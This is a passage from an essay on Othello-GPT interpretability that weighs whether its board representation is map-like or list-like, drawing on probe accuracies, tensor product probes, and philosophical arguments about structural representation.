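Codes A and B both have a structure that matches the strip, so having a matching structure can't be what makes only code B a map. For code A, we can define a relation R that holds between the vectors for D3 and D4, and between those for D4 and D5, but not between those for D3 and D5. The vectors under R are isomorphic to the squares under adjacency. This definition is valid, but it copies adjacency from the board.

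The mathematician Max Newman raised this problem in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who had held that we know the physical world only through its structure. Newman objected that any collection with enough members has any structure you like, because a relation is just a set of pairs and one can always choose suitable pairs. Saying that some relation or other among the 64 directions matches the board therefore means only that there are at least 64 of them.

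One response is to allow only relations that can be stated without mentioning the board, such as "has a dot product of 0.5 with". That excludes R and keeps code B, but it still allows too much. Shea gives the example of neurons that differ slightly in colour. Relative hue is a physical relation, and some mapping might make the relative hues of a person's neurons match relations among things around that person. The hues would still represent nothing, since no process in the brain responds to them. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, adopts both this example and Shea's remedy, that a correspondence counts only if the system exploits it.

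Place cells in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation, are the standard example of what a map in a network could look like. Each fires when the animal is in a particular place, and cells for adjacent places have strong excitatory connections. In several models of route planning, the brain runs this network "offline" to find a short route to a goal. If so, the pattern of connections affects whether the animal reaches the goal, which is why that pattern is a candidate for a map. The connections only have to preserve which places are near which, and don't have to be spatial themselves.

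Williams splits exploitation into two questions. Causal sensitivity is whether later processing responds to the relation inside the system. Success relevance is whether the system does its task well because that relation matches a particular thing in the world. A frog's brain might be sensitive to distances between patterns of neural activity, and those distances might happen to match the distances between some asteroids in another galaxy, but that match would not explain why the frog catches flies.

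Williams needs a kind of causal sensitivity in which the relation between activations matters, so experiments that change one activation and watch the output don't settle the question. He finds a better example in work by Merullo and colleagues on language models that answer questions about capital cities. Adding a certain vector turned "Poland" into "Warsaw", and adding the same vector turned "China" into "Beijing". The model seems to respond to an offset that is the same for different countries. The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so the result is suggestive but far from a full account of the mechanism.

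On success relevance, Williams discusses an experiment in which Chen and colleagues pushed a model's activations along directions that probes had associated with latitude and longitude. Pushing them away from a city's true coordinates made the model much worse at naming the city's country, and pushing them towards the coordinates helped a little. Williams has two reservations. First, the experiment used existing language models trained only to predict text, so success for them means giving a probable answer, which may not be a true one. Second, Chen and colleagues did not test any rival structure, such as the statistics of which place names occur together. A model might match the globe only because the way people write about places matches the globe.

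Random Othello games remove the first difficulty, because in them a probable continuation is just a legal one. The rival structure is still a problem, because neighbouring squares tend to fill up around the same stage of the game and to flip together, so a table of how often squares share a state would look somewhat like the board. A network might give neighbours overlapping directions because of those correlations, without using the overlap to determine which squares touch. Williams proposes adjusting the geometry of the activations to fit one structure more tightly, then the other, and comparing how much each change helps. In Othello the two structures should differ at the centre, for instance, where the squares touch their neighbours like any others but are never empty.

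The geometry can even change without changing any decoded state. For example, we can add to code B a fourth dimension that the three read-out vectors ignore, and give the directions for D3 and D5 a component of 0.71 in it. The probes still read all 27 strips correctly, but the dot product of D3 and D5 rises from 0 to 0.5, as high as that of true neighbours. If a network then predicted moves as though D3 and D5 touched, it would be using the angles as a map. Unchanged predictions would be weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the network might use angles only within the original three dimensions. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026), a study of a model trained on taxi routes, likewise treats isomorphism and exploitation as separate conditions.

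### Does a sum of vectors have parts?

Maps and lists both have reusable parts, but it is not obvious that a vector like (0.5, −0.5, −0.71) does. In 1988 Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that defenders of neural networks face a dilemma. If a network's representations have no constituents, the network can't explain the systematicity of thought. If they do, the network is only a way of building a language of thought out of neurons, and adds nothing to psychology.

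Paul Smolensky tried to escape between the two with tensor products, which he set out in a 1990 paper. Each role, here a square, has a vector *r*ₛ, and each filler, here a square state, has a vector *f*. Binding a filler to a role means multiplying every number in one by every number in the other, which gives a small table of numbers. The whole board is the sum of these tables:

*B* = Σₛ *r*ₛ ⊗ *f*₍state of *s*₎

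For example, let mine be (1, 1), theirs (1, −1) and empty (−1, 0), and use code A for the roles. The strip with D3 mine, D4 theirs and D5 empty becomes a table with the rows (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 0). To find what is on D4, take the dot product of the D4 row with each filler. The scores are 0 for mine, 2 for theirs and −1 for empty, so D4 is theirs. With code B for the roles, each row would mix the states of different squares, but the read-out vectors for B would separate them.

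In this form, the dot product of two bound pairs is the dot product of their roles times the dot product of their fillers, so the directions for different squares must overlap in the same pattern for "mine" as for "theirs", up to a scaling factor. We would not expect this match in a network that had learned 192 unrelated facts, one for each square and state.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that the tensor product doesn't have constituents in the sense that matters. They held that a classical constituent is present whenever the whole is, as "D4" is whenever someone writes "D4 is mine". But when the strip is (0.5, −0.5, −0.71), it contains only those three numbers, and the vector for D4 isn't among them. One can also split the same vector into parts in infinitely many ways, for example as 0.5, −0.5 and −0.71 times the three directions of code A, which corresponds to no real position.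 On their view only the actual activations can cause anything, so the supposed parts can't explain what the system does. They also argued that Smolensky had shown at most that a network *can* be systematic, when what needs explaining is that minds always are.

Smolensky accepted that the causes operate at the level of individual units, but held that the constituents still belong in the explanation. Linearity gives his view some support. Applying a linear operation to a sum gives the same result as applying it to each term and adding the results. For instance, multiplying the strip in code B by −1 turns every "mine" into "theirs" and the reverse, at every square, and leaves "empty" unchanged. The operation acts on the parts although no part appears separately in the vector. A vector can be split in infinitely many ways, but most would be useless for describing what such an operation does to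 the game.

This defence is weaker for real transformers, because their neurons suppress low values, and that step doesn't act on each term of a sum separately. Whether it still follows the division into parts has to be checked case by case. Lee and colleagues fit Smolensky's form to Othello-GPT but avoid claiming that the network itself computes with tensor products.

This dispute does not by itself settle whether a code is a map or a list. Codes A and B both fit Smolensky's scheme, since the sum at the start of this section is a tensor product whose fillers are the single numbers 1, −1 and 0. If Fodor and McLaughlin are right, neither code has classical constituents, which is a bigger problem for the list, since a list of propositions is supposed to be made of sentences. If Smolensky is right, both codes have parts, and we still need to know whether the network uses the relations among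 the roles.

### Features spread over a space

Most research on probes treats a feature as a single quantity, such as whether D4 is mine. In *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*, Yocum, Allen and colleagues (2026) study features that are functions over a space, which they call feature fields. A weather map, for example, gives a temperature for every place. Their own examples include belief distributions, which give a probability for each possible value of something. An Othello position is also a feature field, with the 64 squares as the space and the square states as the values.

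Their method, linear field probing, gives every point *s* of the space its own vector φ(*s*), and the value at that point is the dot product φ(*s*) · *x*. A separate linear probe for each square already does this, but Yocum and colleagues also treat the vectors together as an embedding, a copy of the space inside activation space whose shape can be studied. They prove that the geometry of this embedding completely determines which functions the activations can represent linearly.

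The shape of φ limits which boards a code can store. Suppose that on the strip φ is (1, 1) for D3, (1, 2) for D4 and (1, 3) for D5, so that the three points are evenly spaced on a straight line in the right order, like an ideal map. If the activations are (*p*, *q*), the values along the strip are *p* + *q*, *p* + 2*q* and *p* + 3*q*, which always change at a steady rate. No choice of *p* and *q* gives 1, −1, 1, the values for mine, theirs, mine. A code like this can store where one thing is, as a language model might store the latitude and longitude of a city, but not what is on every square.

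A network that keeps all 64 squares linearly readable needs 64 independent directions, so its code can't be a two-dimensional copy of the board. It can only partly reflect the board's layout, with directions for neighbouring squares overlapping more than those for distant ones. If the *read-out* vectors for neighbours had a dot product of 0.5, the shortest vector for a strip of three mine would have a squared length of 2, while mine, theirs, mine would need 10. With read-outs at right angles, both would need 3. Overlapping read-outs therefore shorten the vectors needed for smooth patterns and lengthen those needed for alternating ones. In Code B, the written directions overlap and the order reverses, with squared lengths of 5 for three mine and 1 for the alternating strip.

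*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) applies field probes to a continuous quantity, the mean of a bell curve that a language model had to infer. The paper trains a probe for each of nine values of the mean, from 300 to 700. Probes for nearby values are similar, and a probe for one value works on others only if they are close. As the values get further apart, performance and probe similarity fall in matching ways, so here the geometry agrees with a test that doesn't use angles.

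The LessWrong post *belief manifolds and how to steer along them* lists four properties of such a field. The values are easy to separate at all layers, the probe directions change smoothly with the value, one can interpolate between trained probes, and probes transfer only to nearby values. The last two are hard to apply to Othello. Interpolation between the probes for D3 and D4 has no clear meaning because there is no square between them. Transfer from D3 to D4 is hard to interpret because neighbouring squares often share a state, so a probe that reads only D3 would score above chance on D4.

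A feature field over the board is map-like only if the space it covers has a layout, with some squares next to others, and the network uses that layout. Being a feature field is not enough, because a list is also a function, from names to facts.

### What each format predicts

The last kind of evidence concerns how the network applies the flanking rule. In the simplest case, a move flanks one disc, so the rule involves three squares in a line: one empty, one theirs and one mine. An 8 × 8 board has 336 such lines, counting each direction separately, or 304 without those that begin on one of the four centre squares. A network that treats the board as a list could learn a separate rule for each line, and might get some right and others wrong. A network that treats it as a map could use the same relation, "one step further in this direction", for every line.

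A transformer has no built-in way to apply the same neuron at different places on the board, so it may need many neurons even if it encodes the board as a map. The weights of the neuron for one line would then look like a shifted copy of the weights of the neuron for the next.

| Test | List of propositions | Map | Does it tell them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding each square | Works | Works | No |
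| Geometry of the square directions | No match with the board beyond what the data and the probing method produce | Overlap follows distance on the board | Partly, since an unused match proves little |
| Separable constituents | Reusable codes for squares and states | The same | No, but they count against 192 unrelated facts |
| Edits to one square | Predicted moves change to fit | The same | No |
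| Edits to spatial relations, with states unchanged | No effect, or general damage | Predicted moves fit the altered layout | Yes, if the second result occurs |
| Rules for different lines | Separate, and able to fail one at a time | Shared, or repeated in shifted form | Yes, for the most part |
| Empty squares | A separate entry, or none if the list is complete | A blank, or a marker of their own | Weakly |

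## What do the states "mine", "theirs" and "empty" show about the format?

Li and colleagues trained their linear probes to tell black discs from white ones, and the probes mostly failed. In 2023 Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, found the reason while looking at single neurons in the released Othello-GPT, some of which were active on every other move. One neuron in the sixth layer was active on black's turns when D2 was white and E3 black, and on white's turns when D2 was black and E3 white. For the player to move, both conditions mean that D2 is theirs and E3 is mine. If C1 is also empty, this diagonal makes C1 a legal move.

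Nanda then trained linear probes only on positions with black to move, and they recovered the board state almost perfectly. The same probes worked fairly well on white's turns once he swapped "black" and "white" in their outputs. The direction that separated black from white on black's turns was nearly the opposite of the one that did so on white's turns. A single direction could therefore work on every turn if it separated "mine" from "theirs".

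### The probe scores

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested this idea on the synthetic version of Othello-GPT. They trained linear probes on the residual stream at eight depths to label every square mine, theirs or empty, and scored them on 1,000 new games. These are the percentages of squares that each kind of probe got right:

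| Depth | Black, white or empty (linear) | Black, white or empty (non-linear) | Mine, theirs or empty (linear) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| 2 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| 5 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| 6 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| 7 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

Always guessing a square's most common state at that point in the game is 61.8% accurate. The linear probe for black and white reaches only about 75% accuracy, while the linear probe for mine and theirs exceeds 99% and is slightly more accurate than the non-linear probe.

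The same depth number probably doesn't refer to the same layer for all three probes. The two probes for black and white seem to start before layer 1, where the stream contains only the latest move and its place in the sequence. The probe for mine and theirs can't start there, because a probe at that point gets only 76.8% even at telling empty squares from occupied ones, so it probably starts after layer 1. The conclusion doesn't depend on this, since the linear probe for black and white hardly changes after depth 1.

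Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own eight-layer model and got nearly the same numbers. Their probes for black and white scored between 74.9% and 75.8% at every layer, while their probes for mine and theirs rose from 90.8% after layer 1 to 99.5% after layer 6. In Garg's replication, linear probes scored 74.5% for black and white and 98.6% for mine and theirs. A non-linear probe for mine and theirs did no better than the linear one. Garg's linear probe for mine and theirs also closed 92% of the gap between his baseline without flips and a perfect score, so its score, unlike the one for black and white, is good evidence that the network tracks flips.

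Hazineh and colleagues also trained smaller models. The smallest, with one layer and one attention head, predicted a legal move about 95% of the time. Probes correctly read roughly 91% of squares from a one-layer model, about as many as from the first layer of the eight-layer model. But when the researchers altered the encoded board in a one-layer model, its predictions did not change to match, whereas those of a model with four layers and one head did. The one-layer model's board may be decodable but unused, like the word in Millière and Buckner's pond. This experiment averaged over only 50 games, but it is a reason to ask about the format only in the deeper models.

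### Why a weighted sum can't find black and white

None of these papers derives the figure of 75%, so the following is a reconstruction. Let *o* be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is theirs, and let *t* be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then the product *o* × *t*:

| | Black to move | White to move |
|---|---|---|
| **Mine** | black | white |
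| **Theirs** | white | black |

If the stream contains *o* and *t* but not their product, a linear probe's score for "black rather than white" has the form *po* + *qt* + *r*. The scores in the two cells marked black add up to 2*r* because the other terms cancel, and the scores in the two cells marked white also add up to 2*r*. The probe therefore can't give a positive score to both black cells and a negative score to both white ones.

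A lopsided probe could get three of the four cells right, but training doesn't produce one. If the four cells are equally common, neither *o* nor *t* is correlated with colour by itself, and the loss is lowest when *p* and *q* are both zero. The probe then predicts the colour of a disc no better than chance.

The probe can still tell which squares are empty. In Li and colleagues' tests, 47.05% of squares were empty and 52.95% had a disc, so a probe that got every empty square right and half of the others would score 47.05 + 26.5, or about 73.5%. The measured scores are a little higher, mostly 74% to 76%, and up to 79.6% for Li and colleagues. The extra points may come from an imbalance between the players. Every move adds a disc of the mover's colour and flips at least one more, so whoever has just moved tends to have more discs. A probe that can read whose turn it is can guess the other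 player's colour for every disc and be right slightly more than half the time. After C5 C6 D6, for example, black has just moved and holds five of the seven discs.

The same arithmetic explains why the non-linear probes did so well. The expression |*o* + *t*| − 1 equals *o* × *t* for every disc and 0 for an empty square, where *o* is 0. A hidden layer can compute the absolute value of *z* as ReLU(*z*) + ReLU(−*z*), so two hidden units per square are enough. Li and colleagues' probes could therefore have read a linear code for mine and theirs and computed the product themselves.

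Nanda and colleagues decided whose turn it was by whether the move number was odd or even. Cao and colleagues point out that this can fail when a player misses a turn, because odd and even numbers then go with the wrong players. The network can't be relying on odd and even alone, since in Garg's test its predictions were nearly always legal right after a pass. Cao and colleagues also found that linear probes can separate legal moves from moves that would be legal only for the opponent. The evidence suggests that "mine" refers to the player whose turn it actually is.

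### Labels that change when no disc does

The transcript doesn't record colours, but players usually alternate, so counting back through it is enough to tell who made each move. The latest move is theirs, the one before it is mine, and so on. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that draw only on my moves and others that draw only on theirs. According to Hazineh and colleagues, these two types make up 62.5% of the heads in layer 1, nearly all of them in layers 3 and 4, and about a quarter in the last two layers. They appear even in a one-layer model.

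Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, adds that the attention patterns hardly vary from game to game. The heads therefore attend to moves mainly by their place in the sequence, regardless of square. This gives the network a player-relative record of who placed each disc, but not of who owns it now, because flips can change the owner.

Ownership labels also have an odd feature. Suppose that after C5 C6 D6 white plays E6, which flips D6 and E5:

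| | C5 | C6 | D4 | D5 | D6 | E4 | E5 | E6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **White to move** | theirs | mine | theirs | theirs | theirs | mine | theirs | empty |
| **Then black to move** | mine | theirs | mine | mine | theirs | theirs | theirs | theirs |

The five discs that kept their colour all changed label, and the two that flipped kept the same label. This happens on every move. A flipped disc belongs to the opponent before the move and to the mover after it, so it is "theirs" both times for the player whose turn it is.

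Someone recording the board on paper as "mine", "theirs" and "empty" would have to relabel most of it on every turn. Othello-GPT's layers build a new board in the residual stream of each move, so it has no single record to relabel. Nanda and colleagues note that a transformer can't work through the flips one move at a time, because it would need as many layers as there are moves.

The model also cannot copy the finished board from the previous move. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, LessWrong, 2024) explains that an attention head reads the residual streams of earlier moves only as they stand at its own layer, so by the time the previous board is finished, the current one is finished too. Whatever the heads copy from earlier moves must therefore be only partly computed.

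Maar's results suggest that attention heads copy partly computed boards from the streams at earlier moves. On this account, the network computes the board afresh at each move, but uses these earlier boards as well as the transcript. The heads copy each disc's colour, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the disc. If it was the other player's turn at the earlier move, the network has to swap "mine" and "theirs". In Maar's example, the stream at move 19 first represents a disc as "theirs", then as "mine" after an attention layer, apparently because the disc flipped at move 16.

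Maar tested the account on 64,000 games by keeping only the few directions in the residual stream that the account needs, then comparing the attention layers' output with their normal output. The labels agreed on 81.8% of occupied squares. Maar calls the account a rough approximation.

Flips are also easy to read from the stream. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to detect which discs the latest move had flipped, and the probes reached an F1 score of 97%, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. This is exactly the information needed to update the relative labels, since it separates the discs that keep their label from those that change.

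### Whether there is a second copy

The network could carry the board twice, once as mine and theirs and once in some other form. The probes above would then describe only one of the two codes, and the other might have a different format. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* tests for such a copy. The experimenters trained a probe for each square on the stream after the sixth layer, and these probes got 99.4% right. They then removed the probes' directions from the activations and trained new probes on what was left. The new probes got 33%, the rate expected from guessing at random among three states, and the paper concludes that the representation is unique.

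The 33% is too low to support that conclusion. A probe that had learned nothing about the current game could always answer "empty" and be right about 47% of the time, or reach Nanda and colleagues' 61.8% using only the square and the move number. If the experimenters removed only one square's directions at a time, the other 63 squares should also have helped, because neighbouring squares tend to share a state. The low score may therefore come from how they trained or scored the second probe. For example, if they averaged the accuracies for the three states, a probe that always gave the same answer would get 33%.

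Nanda and colleagues report a similar oddity. Their linear probes scored only 34% to 37% on a network with random weights, whereas Li and colleagues' scored over 70% on such a network. A probe can evidently score very low even when the information is present. The test also detects only copies that a linear probe can read as mine, theirs and empty, so the network may have a second copy that the test misses, though no one has found one.

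### A point of view is not a format

Lee and colleagues call Othello-GPT's encoding "egocentric", but it differs from the egocentric maps described in navigation research. Those maps place things relative to the navigator's body, so a door's place on the map changes when the navigator turns round. In Othello-GPT, one fixed probe for D3 works on both black's and white's turns, so the code for the square stays the same whoever is to move. Only the ownership of discs depends on the player. In the same way, two opposing generals could use maps of a valley that are identical except that one marks a hill "ours" and the other marks it "theirs".

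If the network encoded squares by their distance and direction from the latest move, its code would represent spatial relations, and a map would be a natural way to describe the code. Changing the owner labels involves no spatial relations and could happen just as well in a game whose 64 squares had no layout.

One could instead read the labels as indexical propositions. An indexical word, such as "I", "here" or "mine", refers to different things depending on who uses it and when. "D4 is mine" is false when white says it after C5 C6 D6, and true when black says it a move later, though the disc has not changed color. This dependence on the speaker does not favor a list over a map, because maps can be indexical too. The arrow marked "you are here" on a street map is correct only where the sign stands, and would be wrong on a copy posted a mile away.

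The relabelling doesn't seem to help decide between a map and a list, because neither has to be redrawn or rewritten. One could leave a map's markers alone and swap their meanings in the key, and a list's readers could agree that "mine" now means white's whenever black reads it. In the simplified sum of square directions, the corresponding operation is multiplication by −1, which works whether the directions for neighbouring squares overlap or are all at right angles.

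That one such operation could be enough counts against 192 unrelated facts, one for each of the three states of each square. The directions Nanda found on black's and white's turns were nearly opposite, which suggests that "mine" and "theirs" are two ends of one axis for each square. This supports an encoding with reusable parts, but maps and lists of propositions both have those, so it doesn't favor either format.

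A system that reasoned with propositions might store "black holds D4" and "black is to move", and derive "D4 is mine" when it needed to. Othello-GPT seems to hold only the conclusion in a form that a weighted sum can read. This doesn't rule out a list, because a list can contain conclusions without their premises. It rules out one way of using a list, and also one way of using a map, in which the map shows black and white discs with a note of who moves next.

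The task explains the labels whether the encoding is a map or a list of propositions. With relative labels, a network needs one check on each of the 304 shortest lines, for "empty, theirs, mine", and that check works for both players. With black and white labels, it would need two patterns per line, and which one applied would depend on whose turn it was. In random games, the absolute colours have no further use once the relative ones are known. Nanda and colleagues remark that the choice looks "perfectly sensible" in hindsight, given the game's symmetry.

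They also draw from it the more general warning that whether an encoding looks linear depends on which feature a researcher looks for. If a neuron in a model of physics tracks the squared distance between two objects, someone looking for distance would call the code non-linear, while someone who knew that gravity depends on the squared distance would call it linear. Li and colleagues made this kind of mistake, and researchers looking for a map could repeat it. A probe that classifies 64 squares one at a time gives 64 separate outputs whatever the format, so someone who finds no grid among them may have tested for the wrong property.

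### Whether "empty" is a mark or the lack of one

To tell whether a square outside the centre is empty, the network only has to check whether that square's name has appeared in the transcript. Nanda and colleagues traced how the first layer does this. For each move, they computed the vector that each of the layer's attention heads adds to later streams, which they called PLAYED, and compared it with the direction their probe used for EMPTY on the same square. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones, averaged −0.862 across the 60 playable squares, so PLAYED points roughly opposite to EMPTY.

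The timing fits this account. A probe that only distinguishes empty from occupied squares is 76.8% accurate before the first layer's attention heads and 98.9% accurate just after them, before that layer's neurons act. Nanda and colleagues also compared 4,569 partial games containing a given move with legal versions in which another move replaced it. When A4 was my move, heads 4 and 7 carried the information that it was no longer empty, and when it was theirs, heads 1, 3 and 8 did.

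The attention heads write something when a player takes a square, and nothing for a square no one has played on. This resembles a map on which a blank means no disc. But the probe has a direction for "empty", just as it does for "mine" and "theirs", which looks more like a list that includes the proposition "E6 is empty".

The two descriptions are harder to tell apart than they sound. Suppose there were only three playable squares, and the vectors *e*₁, *e*₂ and *e*₃ represented each one being empty. One network adds the vector for each empty square. Another subtracts the vector for each occupied square. After a move on the first square, the first network's stream contains *e*₂ + *e*₃ and the second's contains −*e*₁. The difference is *e*₁ + *e*₂ + *e*₃ whichever squares are full, so it carries no information about the game.

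A probe can't detect that constant if it is free to adjust its own. Lee and colleagues also noted that one can add the same vector to a probe's weights for all three states, which leaves its predictions unchanged. If that vector is minus the EMPTY weights, EMPTY has no direction left, and mine and theirs are each measured relative to it. One could remove the direction for mine in the same way. Such an adjustment would change the cosine of −0.862. A direction labelled EMPTY is therefore no evidence that the network writes anything to mark a square as empty.

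Looking at how the network uses the information doesn't help much either. A neuron that checks whether C1 is empty has its own fixed threshold, and a different threshold can make up for a different constant. The network adds marks for played squares move by move, but the constant could include 60 "empty" marks that those additions cancel one by one.

In the code for colours that Lee and colleagues' tensor product probe learned, one axis separates empty from occupied and a second separates mine from theirs. The probe needs at least two dimensions for colours to be accurate, but this doesn't by itself show that EMPTY is a state in its own right, because the requirement follows from the probe's design. A one-dimensional probe without added constants scores each state by multiplying a single number read from the stream by a number for that state. The highest score always goes to one of the two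 extreme states and never to the one in between, so the probe would fail even if the network did put empty halfway between mine and theirs.

The timing is better evidence that occupancy and ownership are separate properties. The network has computed which squares are occupied before the first layer's neurons act, but probes for all three states reach 99% accuracy only around the fifth layer. A map could represent the two properties as a disc and its colour, and a list could represent them as "D6 is occupied" and "D6 is mine".

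The four centre squares are an exception because they start with discs on them. D4, for example, never appears in a transcript, so no head writes PLAYED for it, yet the network doesn't treat it as empty. The absence of PLAYED therefore doesn't mean the same thing on every square. A map could allow for this by including the four starting discs in advance, and a list could start with four fixed entries.

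## Do the directions for the 64 squares mirror the layout of the board?

Linear probes that classify squares as MINE, THEIRS or EMPTY from Othello-GPT's activations are more than 99% accurate. This can't show that the network stores the board as a list, because the method already treats the board as a list by training a separate classifier for each square. Randomly renaming the squares and retraining would produce the same 64 classifiers under different names, with the same accuracy, so the accuracy gives no information about which squares touch.

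If the classifiers' weight vectors for neighbouring squares are more alike than those for distant squares, the encoding may mirror the board's layout. This evidence is unreliable, because probe weights are directions for reading out information and needn't share the geometry of the representations the network produces. Researchers first looked for this pattern by eye.

### Plots of the probe weights

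Li and colleagues drew the first plots of these directions. They reduced the 512 dimensions to three with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the axes along which a set of points varies most. Each square became a point in three-dimensional space, and they drew lines between the points of neighbouring squares. If the points were arranged like the board, the lines would look like a net rather than a tangle.

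Li and colleagues plotted the directions for the championship network, the synthetic network and a network with random weights. The plots for the two trained networks somewhat resembled the board. But the plot for the random network, which had learned nothing about Othello, was also "a somewhat jumbled version of the board's grid". Li and colleagues suggest that the grid may reflect correlations between neighbouring squares.

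A grid could appear even in a network with random weights. A probe on such a network has to predict what is on D4 from traces of the moves so far. What happens to the disc on D4 tends to happen to discs near it, so the probe gives weight to moves on nearby squares. The probe for D5 gives weight to many of the same moves, so the two probes end up similar. The grid would then come from the games and the probes' training, and the network would supply only a scrambled record of the moves.

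The plots of linear probes have a second weakness. Li and colleagues trained those probes to tell black from white, but no weighted sum of the activations can do this well, so the plotted vectors mostly reflect whether a square is empty.

Beckmann and Queloz removed this weakness by repeating the analysis with Nanda and colleagues' probes, which do read the whole board. They pooled all the probe directions at layer 7 and reduced them to two dimensions. Directions for adjacent squares lie next to each other, and the rows and columns form roughly straight lines. This plot matches the board more closely than the earlier ones.

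They use this plot in what they call the "argument from isomorphism", a reply to sceptics who doubt that finding a board in a network with a classifier is enough to show that the network represents one. Othello-GPT could have arranged its directions at random and encoded which squares touch in some other way, but the plot suggests that it didn't. If so, the arrangement of the directions mirrors the board before any classifier labels a disc, and sceptics have to explain that as well as the classifier's success.

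Beckmann and Queloz call the evidence preliminary. They didn't test whether the network relies on the arrangement, and they accept that the probing method may produce part of it, as the results from the random network suggest. They are reasonably certain that a structural isomorphism is present in some form, but leave open how the network might use it.

The plot alone doesn't seem to justify even "reasonably certain." It has no random-network baseline, the control that made the first plots hard to interpret. PCA can also produce a grid from faint similarities between directions, as long as no other pattern is stronger. If the similarity between two squares' directions falls off smoothly with their distance, the strongest components are slow waves across the board, one running from top to bottom and another from left to right. Plotting each square by its values on these two waves gives a grid,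 slightly squeezed at the edges. Sixty-four nearly perpendicular directions with a slight overlap between neighbours would therefore give the same picture as 64 directions lying flat in a plane. Othello-GPT's directions can't lie in a plane, since the network keeps every square readable, so the plot leaves out most of what they contain.

### Seven models and their nearest neighbours

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, object to probing altogether. They argue that a probe can pick up accidental correlations, and that it misses spatial relations because it doesn't show how information is arranged across the whole network. They say PCA plots only partly solve this problem, because how meaningful the arrangement is can't be quantified.

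Yuan and Søgaard trained seven models (GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5) on the two sets of games that Li and colleagues had used. After training on the full synthetic set, every model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. They conclude from two kinds of evidence that the models also "induce the Othello board layout".

The first kind compares models with each other. They took the vectors that two models compute at the same move of the same game and looked for a linear map from one set to the other. In some runs they specified which vectors corresponded, and in others the procedure had to infer this. After mapping, the average cosine similarity between a pair of models ranged from 69% to 97%. This comparison doesn't use the layout of the board, so two models that each stored a list of 64 unrelated facts could align just as well. The scores are therefore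 evidence about whether models converge, but not about whether they converge on a map.

The high scores may not reflect the board at all. For this test, Yuan and Søgaard used models trained on only 20,000 games. GPT-2 and BART aligned at 93.1% on synthetic games, but after that much training, GPT-2's top prediction was illegal 26.8% of the time and BART's 31.7%. With error rates this high, the alignment may come mainly from something simpler than the board, such as how far the game has gone.

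The second kind of evidence does concern layout. For a given position, Yuan and Søgaard took the model's preferred move and looked up which other squares had the most similar embeddings. In the examples they discuss from their two best models, the closest embedding belonged to a square next to the preferred one. A square picked at random from the other 59 playable squares would be a neighbour at most 8 times in 59. The result is suggestive, but it rests on a few example positions, without a baseline or a count of how often it holds. The embeddings are also vectors for moves, so a network could give similar vectors to the moves D3 and D2 and still record what is on those squares as two unrelated facts.

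### A probe that shares one code for squares

Lee and colleagues changed the probe itself. Nothing ties together the 192 weight vectors of an ordinary linear probe. Their tensor product probe has to compose every reading from a code for the square and a code for the state. It learns a vector *r* for each square, a vector *f* for each of the three states, and a linear map *M* from the residual stream to a small table *B*, called the binding matrix. The score for square *s* being in state *c* is

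score(*s*, *c*) = *r*ₛᵀ *B* *f*꜀

In the version that Lee and colleagues analyse most closely, a square vector has 52 numbers and a state vector has 2. To read D4, the probe uses *M* to turn the stream's 512 numbers into a table with 52 rows and 2 columns. It then multiplies each row by the matching number in D4's vector and adds up the rows, which leaves two numbers. The probe picks the state whose vector has the largest dot product with those two numbers. Only *B* changes from move to move, while the square vectors, the state vectors and *M* stay fixed after training.

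This probe reaches 99% accuracy at layer 7 with 57.5% as many weights as the linear probe. In a second version, Lee and colleagues replaced the 64 square vectors with eight row vectors and eight column vectors. D4's code is then the product of the vector for row D and the vector for column 4, and *B* becomes a three-way table. These are the sizes and scores, together with those for a linear probe cut down by a standard compression method:

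| Probe | Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, 192 separate vectors | 98,304 | 99% |
| Tensor product, 52 numbers per square and 2 per state | 56,582 | 99% |
| Row by column, 8 numbers each and 2 per state | 65,670 | about 99% |
| Linear, cut to 80 directions | 56,320 | 85% |
| Linear, cut to 120 directions | 84,480 | 99% |

Cao and colleagues refitted the probe with 52 and 2 numbers, using their own training recipe and the stream after a different layer. Its accuracy was 99.20%, against 99.37% for a linear probe trained on the same positions. The probe with shared codes therefore made about a quarter more errors, but both error rates are below 1%, so the basic result still holds.

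The row-by-column probe combines eight row numbers with eight column numbers, which makes 64 slots, one per square. A probe of this size can imitate any 64 separate classifiers, including classifiers for 64 unrelated facts. The first version can also do this when its square vectors have 64 numbers. The row-by-column result therefore doesn't show that the network divides the board into rows and columns. Lee and colleagues work this out in an appendix, and call the full-size probe a reparameterisation of the linear one.

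They also found that the eight row vectors in the full-size version are almost perpendicular to one another, as are the eight column vectors. In a product code, the overlap between two squares is the overlap between their rows times the overlap between their columns. D3 and D4 share a row, but columns 3 and 4 have an overlap of about zero, so the two squares do too. By the same calculation, every square is nearly perpendicular to every other. D3 is no closer to D4 than to H8, so the code the probe learns at full size doesn't reflect the board's layout.

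The evidence for shared structure must therefore come from the smaller probe. Fifty-two numbers can't give each of 64 squares its own slot, so the readings for some squares must be weighted sums of the readings for others. The probe must use the same weights on both axes of the state code, which together encode whether a square is occupied and whose disc is on it. A network could relate squares differently for occupancy than for ownership, and it would then fail this test. The probe still gets 99% right, which is evidence that a single code for squares serves both.

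### How much the smaller size proves

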